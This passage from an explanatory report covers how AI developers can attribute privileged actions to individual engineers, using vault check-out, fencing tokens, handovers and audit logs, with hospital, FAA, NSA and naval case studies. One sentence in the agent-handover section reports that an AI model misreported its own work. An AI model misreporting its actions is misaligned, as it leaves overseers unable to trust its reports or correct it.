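Each extra point of felt accountability was associated with a fall of 0.187 points in the intention to break the rules. Vance and colleagues call this a very large effect, because moving across the whole observed range of accountability, 32 points, would lower the intention by nearly six points out of ten. No screen moved anyone nearly that far. Multiplying the screens' effects on felt accountability by 0.187 gives a more realistic estimate. By making people feel more accountable, the photo and details would lower the stated intention by about 0.15 points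 out of ten, and all four features together would lower it by about 0.6. The researchers also report that being identifiable affected intentions directly, apart from felt accountability, but their confidence interval for that effect includes zero, so by their own test they had not shown one.

Participants only stated their intentions and did not open any records, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not observe behaviour in a working system. Participants also had personal accounts whichever screen they saw, so the experiment measured the effect of reminding people that they were identifiable. Moving from a shared account to a personal one might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test this. Nobody seems to have replicated it independently. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at a Taiwanese medical centre, complicates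 the finding. The more monitoring employees perceived, the less their intention to comply depended on how certain they thought punishment was. The survey also measured intentions, in a convenience sample from one institution.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre, where a monitoring system flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018 for opening patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night, saying that it had identified them as having opened a record with no known work-related purpose and that this violated privacy. The other 225 heard nothing until the trial ended. Four of the emailed employees (2%) opened records without permission again during those months, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

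The difference is far too large to be chance, but the study describes the employees as randomly selected for the email even though it is labelled a nonrandomised trial. One of its authors works for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and it covers only one hospital for seven months. The email told employees both that they had been identified and that the act was a violation, so the trial cannot show which message worked.

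All 444 had already broken the rules once, even though the hospital could identify them. Individual accounts may have deterred colleagues who never appeared in the data, but they had not deterred these employees. A prompt message from someone who had noticed was nearly always enough to stop them from doing it again. An AI developer could do the same with little effort by sending Osei a message on Friday evening to ask why the filter was still off. Such a message would do little against someone who meant to steal the weights, because that person needs to succeed only once.

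## Allowing only one operator at a time

If Osei and Brandt both have a root session open when somebody deletes a file at 3:15, the logs may leave an investigator with two candidates. Exclusive access prevents this by letting at most one identified person use a given privileged role at a time, so every action in that role during that period can be traced to one session. Dozens of engineers may still take turns in the role, so exclusive access is different from reserving a powerful model for a few leaders.

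### Checking out a password

For a shared account such as root, companies usually run exclusive access through a password vault:

1. Osei logs in to the vault with his own account and hardware key.
2. He asks for the root account on a particular server and gives a reason. If Brandt has it, the vault displays when it will be free.
3. The vault grants him the account for a fixed time, after a colleague's approval if the rules require one, and blocks everyone else.
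4. The vault either shows him a password that will stop working when he returns the account, or logs him in without showing him the password at all.
5. He returns the account, or the time runs out.
6. The vault changes the password on the server.

The vault described in Devolutions' *Check-out and check-in* can require a second proof of identity at check-out, which ties the access more closely to a person than an earlier login would.

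If the password didn't change at the end, Osei could write it down and log in on Thursday while Brandt had the account, and the vault's record would name only Brandt. NetIQ's vault resets the password after every return. In the older product version that Delinea's *Checkout Overview* covers, the reset is optional. Oracle's vault lets only one person check out an account at a time by default, but a company can mark the account as shared. Oracle's *Working with Privileged Accounts* warns that a user can still use a shared account's password after returning it.

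Delinea describes exclusive check-out as a guarantee that the person who had the password was the only one with proper credentials at the time. According to its manual, however, "unlimited administrators" can open a password that someone else has checked out, so an investigator would have to rule them out separately.

Changing the password also does not end a session that is already open. The vault in Okta's *Checkout* changes the password when the time runs out, but it leaves open sessions running and does not replace SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in without a password. If Osei's time expires at 3:00 and Brandt checks out the account at 3:05, both may have a root session at 3:15, although the vault's record shows only Brandt's. The arrangement then harms the investigation, because an investigator who trusts it will stop looking after finding Brandt's name.

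Broadcom customers complained of the same problem with remote desktop connections, which stayed open after the vault took the account back. The company replied that this was by design and recommended a stricter option, in which the vault takes the account back only when all connections have closed. That restores exclusivity, but an engineer who forgets to disconnect can keep everyone else out.

Broadcom's *RDP Application sessions swapping on PAM* describes another case, in which several administrators used one Windows account. When one of them disconnected without logging out, the next person to connect could resume that session. Brandt could thus resume a session in which a program Osei had started was still running, with the check-out in her name. A vault can avoid this by logging out the old session before it gives the account to anyone else.

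### Leases and fencing tokens

Check-out controls who can log in. A developer may also want to control who can give commands at a given moment, for example in a console where engineers edit the live system prompt. The simplest tool is a lock, a record that one person has control and that nobody else may act until that person releases it. But if Osei's laptop breaks while he has the lock, nobody can release it. Engineers therefore use a lease, which is a lock that expires unless the holder's computer keeps renewing it.

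A lease introduces a new problem because it can expire without the former holder's program noticing (Kleppmann, 2016). Programs sometimes freeze for minutes, and in one incident at the software platform GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Checking the time just before sending a command doesn't help, since the delay can come between the check and the command's arrival. HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault.

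Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up by one or more each time someone gets the lease. Every command carries its sender's number, and the system that receives the commands refuses any whose number is lower than one it has already seen. Suppose Osei and Brandt take turns at the prompt console, on 15-minute leases:

| Time | What happens | Highest token the prompt server has seen |
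|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Osei's laptop renews his lease, under token 41 | 41 |
| 10:06 | He saves an edit and shuts the laptop before the edit has left it | 41 |
| 10:20 | His lease lapses | 41 |
| 10:21 | Brandt gets the lease and token 42, and saves an edit that removes a faulty line | 42 |
| 10:22 | Osei opens his laptop, which sends his edit with token 41 | 42, so the server refuses the edit |

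Without the token, the server would accept Osei's edit at 10:22. He had started from an older copy of the prompt, so his edit would overwrite Brandt's correction and restore the faulty line. If both engineers used the shared account "prompt-admin", the log would show an edit by that account at 10:22, and the lease record would show that Brandt had control then. An investigator who combined the two records would blame Brandt for a line she had removed a minute earlier.

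The prompt server refused Osei's late edit only because it had already received token 42, which happened because Brandt saved an edit at once. If she had spent her first two minutes reading, the highest number on the server would still have been 41, and it would have accepted Osei's edit. The company can close this gap by having the lease service send each new number to the server before giving the new holder control. A similar gap exists between 10:20 and 10:21, when Osei's lease has lapsed but nobody has a higher number. To refuse his commands in that minute too, the server must also check whether the lease is still valid.

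The tokens also have to come in order. In his notes, Kleppmann mainly criticizes Redlock, a method that spreads a lock over several servers, usually five. Redlock labels each grant with a random value, so a server can't tell which of two grants is newer. Kleppmann also shows that if the clock on one of the five servers jumps forward, two clients can each obtain a majority and act as if they hold the lock. Redlock's author published a rebuttal the next day, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusions. Hazelcast sells a lock that issues rising numbers, and the makers of etcd, a widely used program for coordinating servers, publish a small demonstration of both the fault and the remedy.

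In all of these designs, the receiving system must perform the check. A developer can add the check to a prompt server it wrote itself. For software it bought, it may have to put a gateway in front to perform the check and block every other route, and a command could still be delayed between the gateway and the software.

Investigators can also use the tokens. If the log records the number beside each command, they can trace 41 to Osei's grant even when two computers' clocks disagree. Such an entry would avoid the ambiguity in xAI's "PST".

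### How much to lock

An industrial robot can injure a worker if someone else starts it, so factories have had to decide how much one lock should cover. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), a draft of the standard ISO 10218, defines "single point of control" as the ability to operate a robot so that only one source can start its motion and no other source can override it. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions.

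The source of control in that definition is a device, such as a handheld control unit, so the rule alone does not identify the person holding it. The definition also applies only to starting the robot. An AI developer could do the same by letting only one engineer at a time start a training run or widen an agent's permissions, while letting anyone on duty stop a run or an agent.

The robot maker ABB applies the idea to the whole machine. According to RobotStudio Developer Center's *Control Station Write Access*, a control station with write access has it for all of the controller's resources, including the robot's motion, programs and safety settings. The locking feature that the OPC Foundation specifies for OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, instead lets a program lock a single object, such as one device. The server shows which application and user have the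 lock and how many milliseconds remain on it.

| What one lock covers | Example at an AI developer | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole system | One person may change anything on the servers that run the public model | Any change in that period leads to one person | Everyone else waits, even for unrelated work |
| One role | One person may change safeguards | Other work continues | Someone in another role may be able to cause the same effect |
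| One object | One person may edit a particular prompt | Many people can work at once | Harm may come from two changes under two locks |

The drawback of small locks would matter if, for example, Osei loosened an agent's filter while Brandt gave the same agent internet access. Each would hold the right lock, and the record would identify both correctly, but neither would know that the agent now had both a looser filter and internet access.

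A developer who copied OPC UA's locking rules unchanged could run into two problems. By default, a lock stops others from changing an object but lets them read it. That suits a machine's settings but not model weights, where reading is the dangerous action, so the developer would need the stricter option that shuts other applications out completely. The rules also restrict "other Applications", not other people, so under a literal reading, two engineers using the same web console could both get past the lock.

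When OPC UA grants a lock, it returns only a status code, not a number that rises with each grant. This is less of a weakness than in Kleppmann's example because the same server grants the lock and receives the commands, so it can recognise a late command from an application that no longer has the lock. However, the late command may succeed if nobody has taken the lock since.

Office and government computer systems have a weaker rule. Control AC-10 in NIST's SP 800-53 limits the number of sessions that an account, or a type of account, can have open at once. The organisation chooses the number, and FedRAMP sets it at three for privileged access, according to myctrl.tools. With that limit, three people could have root sessions open at the same time. Even with a limit of one per account, ten engineers with their own administrator accounts could all be logged in at once. NIST notes that the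 control does not cover one person who uses several accounts. A developer that wants exclusive access has to apply a limit of one to the role itself.

### When the holder cannot be reached

If Osei holds the lease and loses his connection in a train tunnel, Brandt may have to wait up to 15 minutes for the lease to expire. A shorter lease would reduce her wait but would interrupt Osei whenever his connection dropped briefly.

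Some leases keep renewing after the operator has left. An OPC UA server restarts the timer whenever the holder's program sends a request, and keeps renewing the lock while that program subscribes to live data from the object. A screen that Osei left open at lunch could therefore hold the lock all afternoon. The renewals show only that his program is running, not where he is. For attribution, it would be better to ask Osei to touch his hardware key every hour or so, as well as before each privileged action.

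Unlike a lease, ABB's write access persists by default when the controller restarts or loses contact with the holder, so a network fault does not let a second person take over a robot halfway through a job. Other people then need a way to take control from an absent holder. A local station, such as the control unit delivered with the robot, can take control from a remote one at any time. A remote station can only send an "appeal", which the holder may grant or ignore. Presumably ABB gives priority to the local station because the robot could hit the person beside it.

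OPC UA's BreakLock command, typically only for administrators, removes another user's lock. The OPC Foundation advises using it with care because it can leave the locked object in an inconsistent state. For instance, Osei might have switched off an old filter and lost his connection before switching on its replacement. Whoever takes over has to look for such half-finished work first.

NIST's general rule for these cases, AC-3(10), provides for audited overrides of access controls, under conditions and by roles that the organisation defines in advance. An AI developer could combine it with ABB's appeal. Brandt asks Osei for control and takes it if he has not replied within two minutes. The system issues a higher token, so his late commands fail, and records both names, the time and her reason. It also sends an alarm to Osei and to someone in security, because if only Brandt's own team received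 it, she could use forced takeovers to push colleagues aside with nobody outside the team to question her. A planned transfer can record much more, since both people are present.

The one-operator limit should not delay stopping an AI system. Waiting for an absent colleague's 15-minute lease to expire would use up half of the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August 2026 procedure allowed for checking an alert.

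### Other people behind one session

Suppose the lease, the tokens and the takeover all work, and the record shows that Osei alone had control at 3:15. Somebody else may still have caused the action, in at least four ways:

- **Screen sharing.** Osei shares his screen on a video call and lets a colleague type. Every command comes from his session, and only the call's own records could show that the colleague was there.
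- **A borrowed key.** The colleague logs in as Osei with his hardware key. The exclusive session is then genuine but belongs to the wrong person.
- **A script left running.** Brandt started a program at 2:50 that deletes files at 3:15, and returned the account at 3:00. NIST's control on ending sessions, AC-12, stops the processes in a session except those that the user specifically created to continue afterwards. Brandt's program would survive.
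- **A second route.** Somebody reaches the server without going through the vault. A customer in Broadcom's *Restrict the Password check-in when an SSH session for a particular account* wanted the vault to refuse a password's return while its user was still connected. Broadcom's answer was that the vault can't monitor activity on a machine that people reach outside its own client.

The last two are easier to handle than the first two. A server can attach the token to every program that starts under a lease. Brandt's script then carries her number, and the server refuses its commands once Osei has a higher one. If there is good reason to keep the script running, it can run under its own identity, with Brandt recorded as the person who started it. A company can also close second routes, or at least compare the server's list of logins with the vault's and investigate any that appear only on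 the server. Screen sharing and borrowed keys leave no such mismatch. The record supports a strong presumption that Osei acted, and he should have a chance to rebut it.

### Requiring two people

Exclusive access lets only one person act at a time. It can be combined with dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Osei might have exclusive control of the server that stores the weights and still need Brandt's approval before he can copy a file from it. If he copies one, the exclusive session identifies him as the person who gave the command, and the approval identifies Brandt as the other person who could have prevented it.

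Dual authorization does more to stop a thief, since Osei would have to persuade or deceive Brandt before taking the weights. A second person would also have to explain the decision afterwards. It fails if Brandt approves everything without reading it or helps with the theft. In its dual authorization control, AC-3(2), NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. For an AI developer, that would mean letting one person stop a run but requiring two to restart it.

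The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule after an insider took its data. Between August 2012 and May 2013, a contractor in Hawaii copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, in what FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) calls the Snowden breach. The agency responded with 40 measures called "Secure-the-Net". Congress asked the Defense Department's Inspector General to check them, and the Inspector General's auditors examined seven of the riskiest at four sites. The government later declassified their report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), with many redactions.

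The NSA had implemented two of the seven measures, partly implemented another two, and not effectively implemented the other three. The two-person rule, one of the partly implemented measures, covered physical access to data centres and machine rooms but not commands, so it would not have stopped an administrator from copying files at a desk. The auditors also saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing keys. After two people entered a room together, as the rule required, one of them could open a rack unrelated to the visit.

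The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General made three other findings relevant to attribution. The NSA had not fully implemented the technology for overseeing what privileged users did. Before the reforms, it did not know how many privileged users it had, and it could not produce the spreadsheet it said it had used to count them. It then withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply, but it treated the resulting count as a reduction, and the number rose steadily afterwards.

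The NSA told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors found that it had reported some as complete after only partial progress, because it had never set out how to measure completion. The NSA accepted the recommendations, but replied that it had acted fast in an emergency and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. That may well be true, but the redactions make it impossible to judge how large the remaining gaps were. The NSA had strong reasons to get a two-person rule right and still had open racks three years later. An AI developer that announces such a rule for its weights should therefore have someone check that the cabinets are locked and that no maintenance account can copy the weights without a second approval.

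### The cost of waiting

Exclusive access causes few delays when people rarely need the role, but many when they need it all day. If 40 engineers each make four 15-minute changes a day to the systems around a model, they need 40 hours of exclusive time a day, so a single lock cannot work. If the changes were spread evenly over 100 separately locked objects, each object would be in use for only 24 minutes a day and few people would have to wait, but in practice many engineers would want the same few objects.

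At three minutes each, second approvals for all 160 changes would take another eight hours a day. There would also be the same risk as when managers have to approve every use of root, that people approve requests without reading them.

Making operators wait also makes the log less accurate. Hospital staff borrowed each other's logins when their own access was slow or insufficient, and an engineer waiting for the lock is similarly tempted to work around it. Brandt might ask Osei, who has the lock, to make her change along with his. It would take him seconds, and the log would attribute her change to him.

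Engineers can avoid most of the queue by preparing changes on separate copies and taking the lock only to publish them. If publishing takes one minute, 160 changes a day need two hours and 40 minutes of exclusive time, which one lock can handle. Twenty AI agents can likewise each work on their own copy of some code, and one identified engineer can then check and publish the results. This approach does not help with work that someone has to do on the live system, such as finding out why a safeguard is failing.

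Not every action needs a lock. If each engineer works through a personal account and the system records that account beside every command, the log can separate Osei's changes from Brandt's even when they work at the same moment. A lock is most useful where the system can record only a shared name such as "root", or where two people's changes could interfere. Kleppmann suggests deciding how strong a lock to use by asking what would happen if it failed. A simple lock will do if two engineers would only run the same test twice and waste some computing time. If they could leave a safeguard half switched off, the company needs leases with fencing tokens, even though the engineers will have to wait.

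## Handing over control on the record

A lock can ensure that only one person has control, but the next person may not know what they are taking over. Suppose Osei is supervising a training run when his shift ends at 15:00. He logs out, and Brandt logs in a minute later. The run continues during that minute with neither of them logged in. The log shows the two sessions, but not whether Osei mentioned an alert from 14:41 or whether Brandt agreed to deal with it. If nobody deals with the alert, Osei can say that he had gone home, and Brandt can say that she had only logged in to look at a graph.

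A handover deals with this by recording that one operator gave up control and another accepted it, along with the unfinished work:

1. Osei offers control of the run to Brandt by name.
2. He briefs her on the state of the run, what he changed and which risks are still open. He does this in writing as well as in conversation, so that an investigator can read it later.
3. Brandt compares the briefing with the live system, asks questions and accepts with her hardware key.
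4. The system withdraws Osei's right to give commands and gives it to Brandt in one step. If any part of the step fails, Osei keeps all of his rights.
5. The system records both names, the time and the briefing.

Osei remains responsible until Brandt accepts the handover, even if his shift has ended. If she is ill or refuses, he has to find someone else or pause the run.

In a one-sided takeover, such as one from an absent colleague, Brandt takes control without any action by Osei. She gets no briefing, and he may not notice that he has lost control. One wrong click can also cause a takeover.

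### How air traffic controllers change over

Air traffic controllers cannot stop the system before a handover, because aircraft are still in the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides their work into positions, such as the radar desk for one sector of airspace. Under the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, only one certified controller may be signed on and responsible for an open position at a time. The exception is the national command centre, where traffic managers work as a team.

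An appendix to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how one controller takes over a position from another. The incoming controller first studies the status displays, listens to the radio and matches the traffic to the flight information, then tells the outgoing controller that the briefing can begin. The outgoing controller describes anything abnormal, the weather, the traffic and which aircraft are in radio contact, and answers questions. Responsibility passes when the incoming controller states, or otherwise indicates, that they have assumed it. The outgoing controller then releases the position and makes a mental note of the time. They stay to check the briefing for omissions and see whether their successor needs help before signing the successor on with the time they noted.

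The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014), an earlier edition of the appendix, explains that so much routine is needed because controllers who rely on memory often forget relevant information. Each position therefore has its own checklist, which managers must review every year. Traffic comes last on the checklist, presumably because it changes fastest. Since July 2026, controllers have had to keep the checklist displayed throughout the briefing.

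The two controllers are equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing. The outgoing controller has to give one, and the incoming controller has to make sure it happens and be satisfied with it. Under the same rule, Osei would be responsible for an omission even if Brandt never asked about it, and Brandt would share responsibility if she accepted control without a briefing. The FAA requires facilities to record the briefing wherever practicable, so an investigator may be able to check what each controller said.

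The position log described in the FAA's *Section 6. Records* lists the position, the controller's initials and the times the controller took and gave up responsibility for it. The log must cover the facility's full operating hours, so a period without a controller is easy to see. Times are in UTC, the international reference time. To correct a paper entry, a controller strikes out the mistake but leaves it legible.

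A software developer could improve on two details. The official time of a changeover comes from one person's memory, but a computer can record the acceptance as it happens. Controllers also sign with two letters, and a facility that runs out of combinations may give the same pair to people in different areas. The FAA's orders describe what controllers should do, but they don't show how often controllers do it or how many accidents it prevents.

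### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and the two ships collided. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

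Sailors on the bridge could control the ship from touch screens at two neighbouring stations, the helm and the lee helm. At 5:19 the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm and leave steering at the helm.

Normally, sailors at both stations had to press buttons before steering could move between them. But about 45 minutes earlier, Sanchez had switched the system to backup manual mode because months of false alarms had made him distrust its automation, as Miller, Rose and colleagues reported for the news organisation ProPublica. In that mode, any station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

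The sequence below combines the account by Miller and colleagues with extracts from the NTSB's report in Professional Mariner.

| Time | What happened | Station with steering |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:20 | The crew moved control of the left propeller to the lee helm, but not yet the right | Helm |
| 5:20:39 | Steering moved to the lee helm as well, and the helmsman reported that he had lost it | Lee helm |
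| Soon afterwards | The crew moved control of the right propeller, and the captain ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller | Lee helm |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at the back of the ship took the steering | Aft station |
| Seconds later | Steering returned to the bridge | Helm |
| 5:23:27 | The sailors at the back took it again | Aft station |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collided | Aft station |

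The steering worked throughout, but for more than two minutes the sailor controlling it did not know he had control. Each screen displayed the name of the controlling station in a small box of green text, which neither he nor the helmsman noticed. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right, and when control moved to the other station, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began drifting left.

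Moving speed control took two steps, one for each propeller, and the helmsman's call interrupted the crew between them. During the transfer the two throttles also came uncoupled, so slowing one no longer slowed the other. Paradies (2017), in *Human Factors Issue in USS John S McCain Crash Not Specifically Identified*, quotes the Navy's finding that the right propeller kept its speed for another 68 seconds. The difference in speed made the ship turn left faster. The situation got worse when the sailor at the aft station took over without checking the controls there, which were set to 33 degrees left.

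A red button at the helm would have restored steering there. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the helmsman reported the problem would probably have prevented the collision. But the helmsman believed it sent steering to the back of the ship. According to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, the officer in charge of the bridge told him not to press the button because she thought the system was still in backup manual mode, but the mistaken transfer had changed the mode. Miller and colleagues report that a sailor on the bridge later pressed the button and took steering back from the aft station, but Professional Mariner reports that nobody pressed it.

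#### Which sailor moved the steering

The investigators knew to the second when steering had moved and which station had received it, but no investigation established which sailor had caused the transfer. The NTSB considered a one-sided transfer from the lee helm likely. Miller and colleagues write that the helmsman, the lee helmsman and the supervisor beside them all denied touching any control that could have moved steering. A confidential Navy report concluded only that someone on watch must have caused the transfer.

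The record of stations, though accurate, therefore did not show which person acted. A log of root sessions can fail in the same way. If each sailor had needed a personal key to accept steering, the log would at least have linked the transfer to one key's holder. That might be impractical on a warship, but engineers who already use hardware keys could do it easily.

#### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures on the bridge. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor because it allowed an unintentional, one-sided transfer. The other contributing factors were the bridge team's loss of awareness of the situation and its failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering.

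The NTSB's statement of probable cause also leaves out the touch screens, although its 27 findings, reproduced by PassageMaker, include one that the screens' design made the crew's errors more likely. Paradies, whose company sells a method of analysing accidents, had already argued that the Navy's report treated a design problem as a training problem.

The probable cause does include the missing handover procedure. The written instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that the crew could do it. When ProPublica built a 3D model of the controls, it found that even the Navy's technical manual did not fully describe how to split steering from speed in backup mode. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) recommended that the Navy write handover procedures,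 make sailors demonstrate that they can transfer control, and use backup manual mode only in emergencies.

Requiring two people to act would probably have prevented the mistaken transfer of steering. It would not have corrected the mismatched throttles, because the lee helmsman also had to know that accepting control could uncouple them. An AI developer should require both sides to accept an ordinary handover and allow one-sided takeovers only in emergencies. Emergency takeovers also go wrong, but people can correct them quickly if they talk to each other. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a civilian mariner who mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control from the back of a ship. Once the bridge noticed, the chief engineer contacted him and returned the steering within a minute.

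### Training runs and agent tasks

A 21-day training run with three shifts a day has 63 shifts and 62 handovers. If each handover takes two people ten minutes, the handovers take about 21 hours of staff time in total, equal to 4% of the run's 504 hours. That is reasonable for a large run but excessive for the hundreds of small experiments a developer may run at once. For those, one person on call could accept responsibility for the whole group and be briefed only on experiments with open alerts.

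At night the operator may be asleep, though reachable by phone. The FAA requires an air traffic controller who is alone on duty to tell neighbouring facilities before leaving the operational area and again on returning. The controller should leave only while not responsible for any aircraft. Similarly, an engineer who is alone on call could tell the security team before boarding a flight, or pause the run if nobody can take over.

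All parts of control over a run have to be transferred together. If Brandt receives the right to change a run's settings while its alerts still go to Osei's phone, she won't know when to step in, and Osei will get alerts he can no longer act on. The crew of the McCain had a similar problem when they had transferred control of one propeller but not the other.

An agent task is harder to hand over than a training run, because some of the instructions may exist only in somebody's memory. Suppose Osei sets an agent to move customer records to a new database over four days, then goes on holiday after two. The agent must not touch the billing records before Thursday, but Osei never wrote that down because he meant to be there. Brandt, who takes over, needs to learn that limit from him, along with the agent's instructions, its permissions, any requests waiting for approval and any other agents it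 has passed work to. The record should keep Osei's name as the person who set the task and add Brandt's as the person supervising it from then on.

The agent can write the briefing, since it has a detailed history of what it has done. Brandt should then compare the briefing with the live system, because an agent can misreport its own work, as OpenAI's Astra model did.

### A handover during an open alert

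Suppose the developer has adopted OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alert, and Osei and Brandt hand over a run while the alert from 14:41 is still open:

| Field | Entry (times in UTC) |
|---|---|
| Work | Training run 417, day 9 of 21 |
| Rights passing | Change settings, pause or resume the run, receive and answer alerts |
| Offer | 14:46:10, Osei to Brandt |
| State | Running normally; latest saved copy made at 14:30 |
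| Changes this shift | 11:20, Osei replaced the script that loads the data; Hall approved it |
| Open alert | 14:41, a program in the run tried to reach an outside address. The firewall blocked it. Osei does not know which program it was |
| Decision due | Pause by 15:11 unless someone shows that the alert is false |
| Incoming operator's checks | 14:49, Brandt opened the alert and the live settings |
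| Question and answer | 14:52, Brandt: "Does the new script use that address?" Osei: "I haven't checked." |
| Acceptance | 14:57:32, Brandt, with her hardware key |
| Transfer | 14:57:32, all rights to Brandt under token 58; Osei's token 57 no longer valid |
| Later addition | 15:03, Osei: "I muted a second alert at 14:44 because it looked like a duplicate." |

At 15:09 Brandt pauses the run, which the log records as a separate action under her name.

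If the new script caused the alert, an investigator can attribute the script to Osei and its approval to Hall. Brandt would not have to explain the script, but if she had let the run continue until 16:00, she could not claim ignorance of the alert. Osei left the muted alert out of the briefing, so he would have to explain any harm that followed from Brandt not knowing about it before 15:03. The record does not prove that Brandt understood the briefing, though her question is good evidence that she read it.

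The deadline stays at 15:11 even though the operator has changed. If each handover restarted the half hour, an alert could stay open all day without anyone breaking the rule.

A reviewer might reasonably ask why they changed over with 14 minutes left to decide. The NTSB concluded that changing the McCain's controls close to other ships had increased the risk of an accident, and Osei could have stayed until somebody settled the alert. But keeping tired people on duty is risky too. The 14 people on the McCain's bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported not having slept at all that night. A training run is easier to hand over safely than a destroyer because it can be paused first. Osei could have done this, and the main downside is usually that some computers sit idle.

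### Failed handovers in the log

Some failures leave a recognisable pattern, though each pattern can also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | What appears in the log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has control | Osei's control ends at 15:00 and Brandt's begins at 15:20, while the run continues | Someone in security was covering and used another log |
| Two people have control | Brandt accepts at 14:57, but the system carries out a command from Osei at 15:02 | The clocks on two computers disagree |
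| Nobody reads the briefing | Brandt accepts a 600-word briefing four seconds after it arrives | They had already talked it through |
| The owner has left | A running job belongs to an account that the company disabled in August | A colleague supervises it, but nobody updated the record |

A developer can search for the first two automatically by checking that every active run has exactly one holder at every moment. It can also prevent most gaps by refusing to let Osei give up control until somebody accepts it. But if Brandt does not turn up and Osei goes home anyway, the log will show Osei in control all evening, and the check will find no gap even though nobody is supervising the run. The first sign would be an unanswered alert or a missed request for Osei to touch his hardware key.

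One quick acceptance proves little, but if Brandt accepts 60 handovers in a row, each within ten seconds, the briefing has probably become a formality. Asking her to type the most urgent open problem and its deadline herself would be better than making her wait two minutes before accepting, since she could wait without reading anything. Typing the answer takes a few seconds if she has read the briefing and is difficult if she has not.

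Many jobs run under their own credentials, so disabling Osei's account when he leaves does not stop them. Before his last day, the company should list every run, scheduled script and agent in his name and find someone to accept or stop each one. A busy manager may instead transfer all 40 jobs to Brandt at once. Each job then has a current employee's name beside it, but the log contains 40 transfers in the same second and no evidence that Brandt knows what any of the jobs does.

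## Writing and protecting the log

Even 40 transfers in the same second leave 40 log entries that an investigator can ask about. How much the investigator learns depends on what the system recorded at the time and whether anyone could change it later.

### What an entry needs

When Osei switched off the filter on dangerous biology questions for a one-hour test and forgot about it, the log might have gained only this line:

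> Fri 18:04 safety-admin updated config OK

If several engineers share the account "safety-admin", an investigator cannot tell which of them acted. The line also leaves out which setting changed, what it was before, which Friday it was and which time zone the clock used. A usable entry for the same change would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Osei, employee 2291 |
| Account | "osei", acting as "safety-admin" |
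| Session | 7714, opened at 17:51 UTC, under token 63 |
| Device | Company laptop 482, with Osei's hardware key |
| Time | Friday 13 November 2026, 18:04:27 UTC |
| Action | Switch off |
| Object | Filter on dangerous biology questions, public model |
| State before | On, version 12 of the rules |
| State after | Off, with no end time |
| Approval | Brandt, 17:58:10 UTC, for one hour |
| Stated reason | "Testing whether the filter blocks harmless vaccine questions" |
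| Result | Succeeded on all 40 servers |

Brandt approved one hour, but the new state has no end time. An investigator could spot the mistake on Monday by comparing those two fields, though a program that checked each entry as it arrived could have spotted it on Friday.

NIST's control AU-3, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces, sets a shorter minimum. A record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities" involved. A shared account name could arguably meet the identity requirement, since NIST's explanation, in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, refers to "user or process identifiers". AU-3 does not require the old and new states, the approval or the reason. A related NIST standard, quoted in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, suggests that organisations consider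 recording the full text of privileged commands. For a system prompt, that would preserve the exact words added or removed, which xAI did not publish after the May incident. Commands sometimes contain passwords, which the system has to mask before it stores the text.

The system should fill in every field except the reason, because an operator who writes his own entry can get it wrong or lie. The reason is only Osei's own account, but it is still useful because he will have to explain the change if he gives a different one on Monday. All the servers should take their time from one source, and each entry should have a running number so that small differences between clocks do not put entries in the wrong order. The log should also record refused attempts, since five failed attempts to open the weights server may matter more than one success. If an agent had switched off the filter, the entry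 would need more fields, including who had set the agent's task.

### If the operator denies it

Osei might deny on Monday that he touched the filter. NIST's control AU-10, in the current wording on FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. Engineers call this non-repudiation. NIST's examples, in STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation*, include an author who denies writing a document and a signatory who denies signing one. Each organisation chooses which actions to cover, but FedRAMP requires them to include adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. These cover Osei's change and Brandt's approval.

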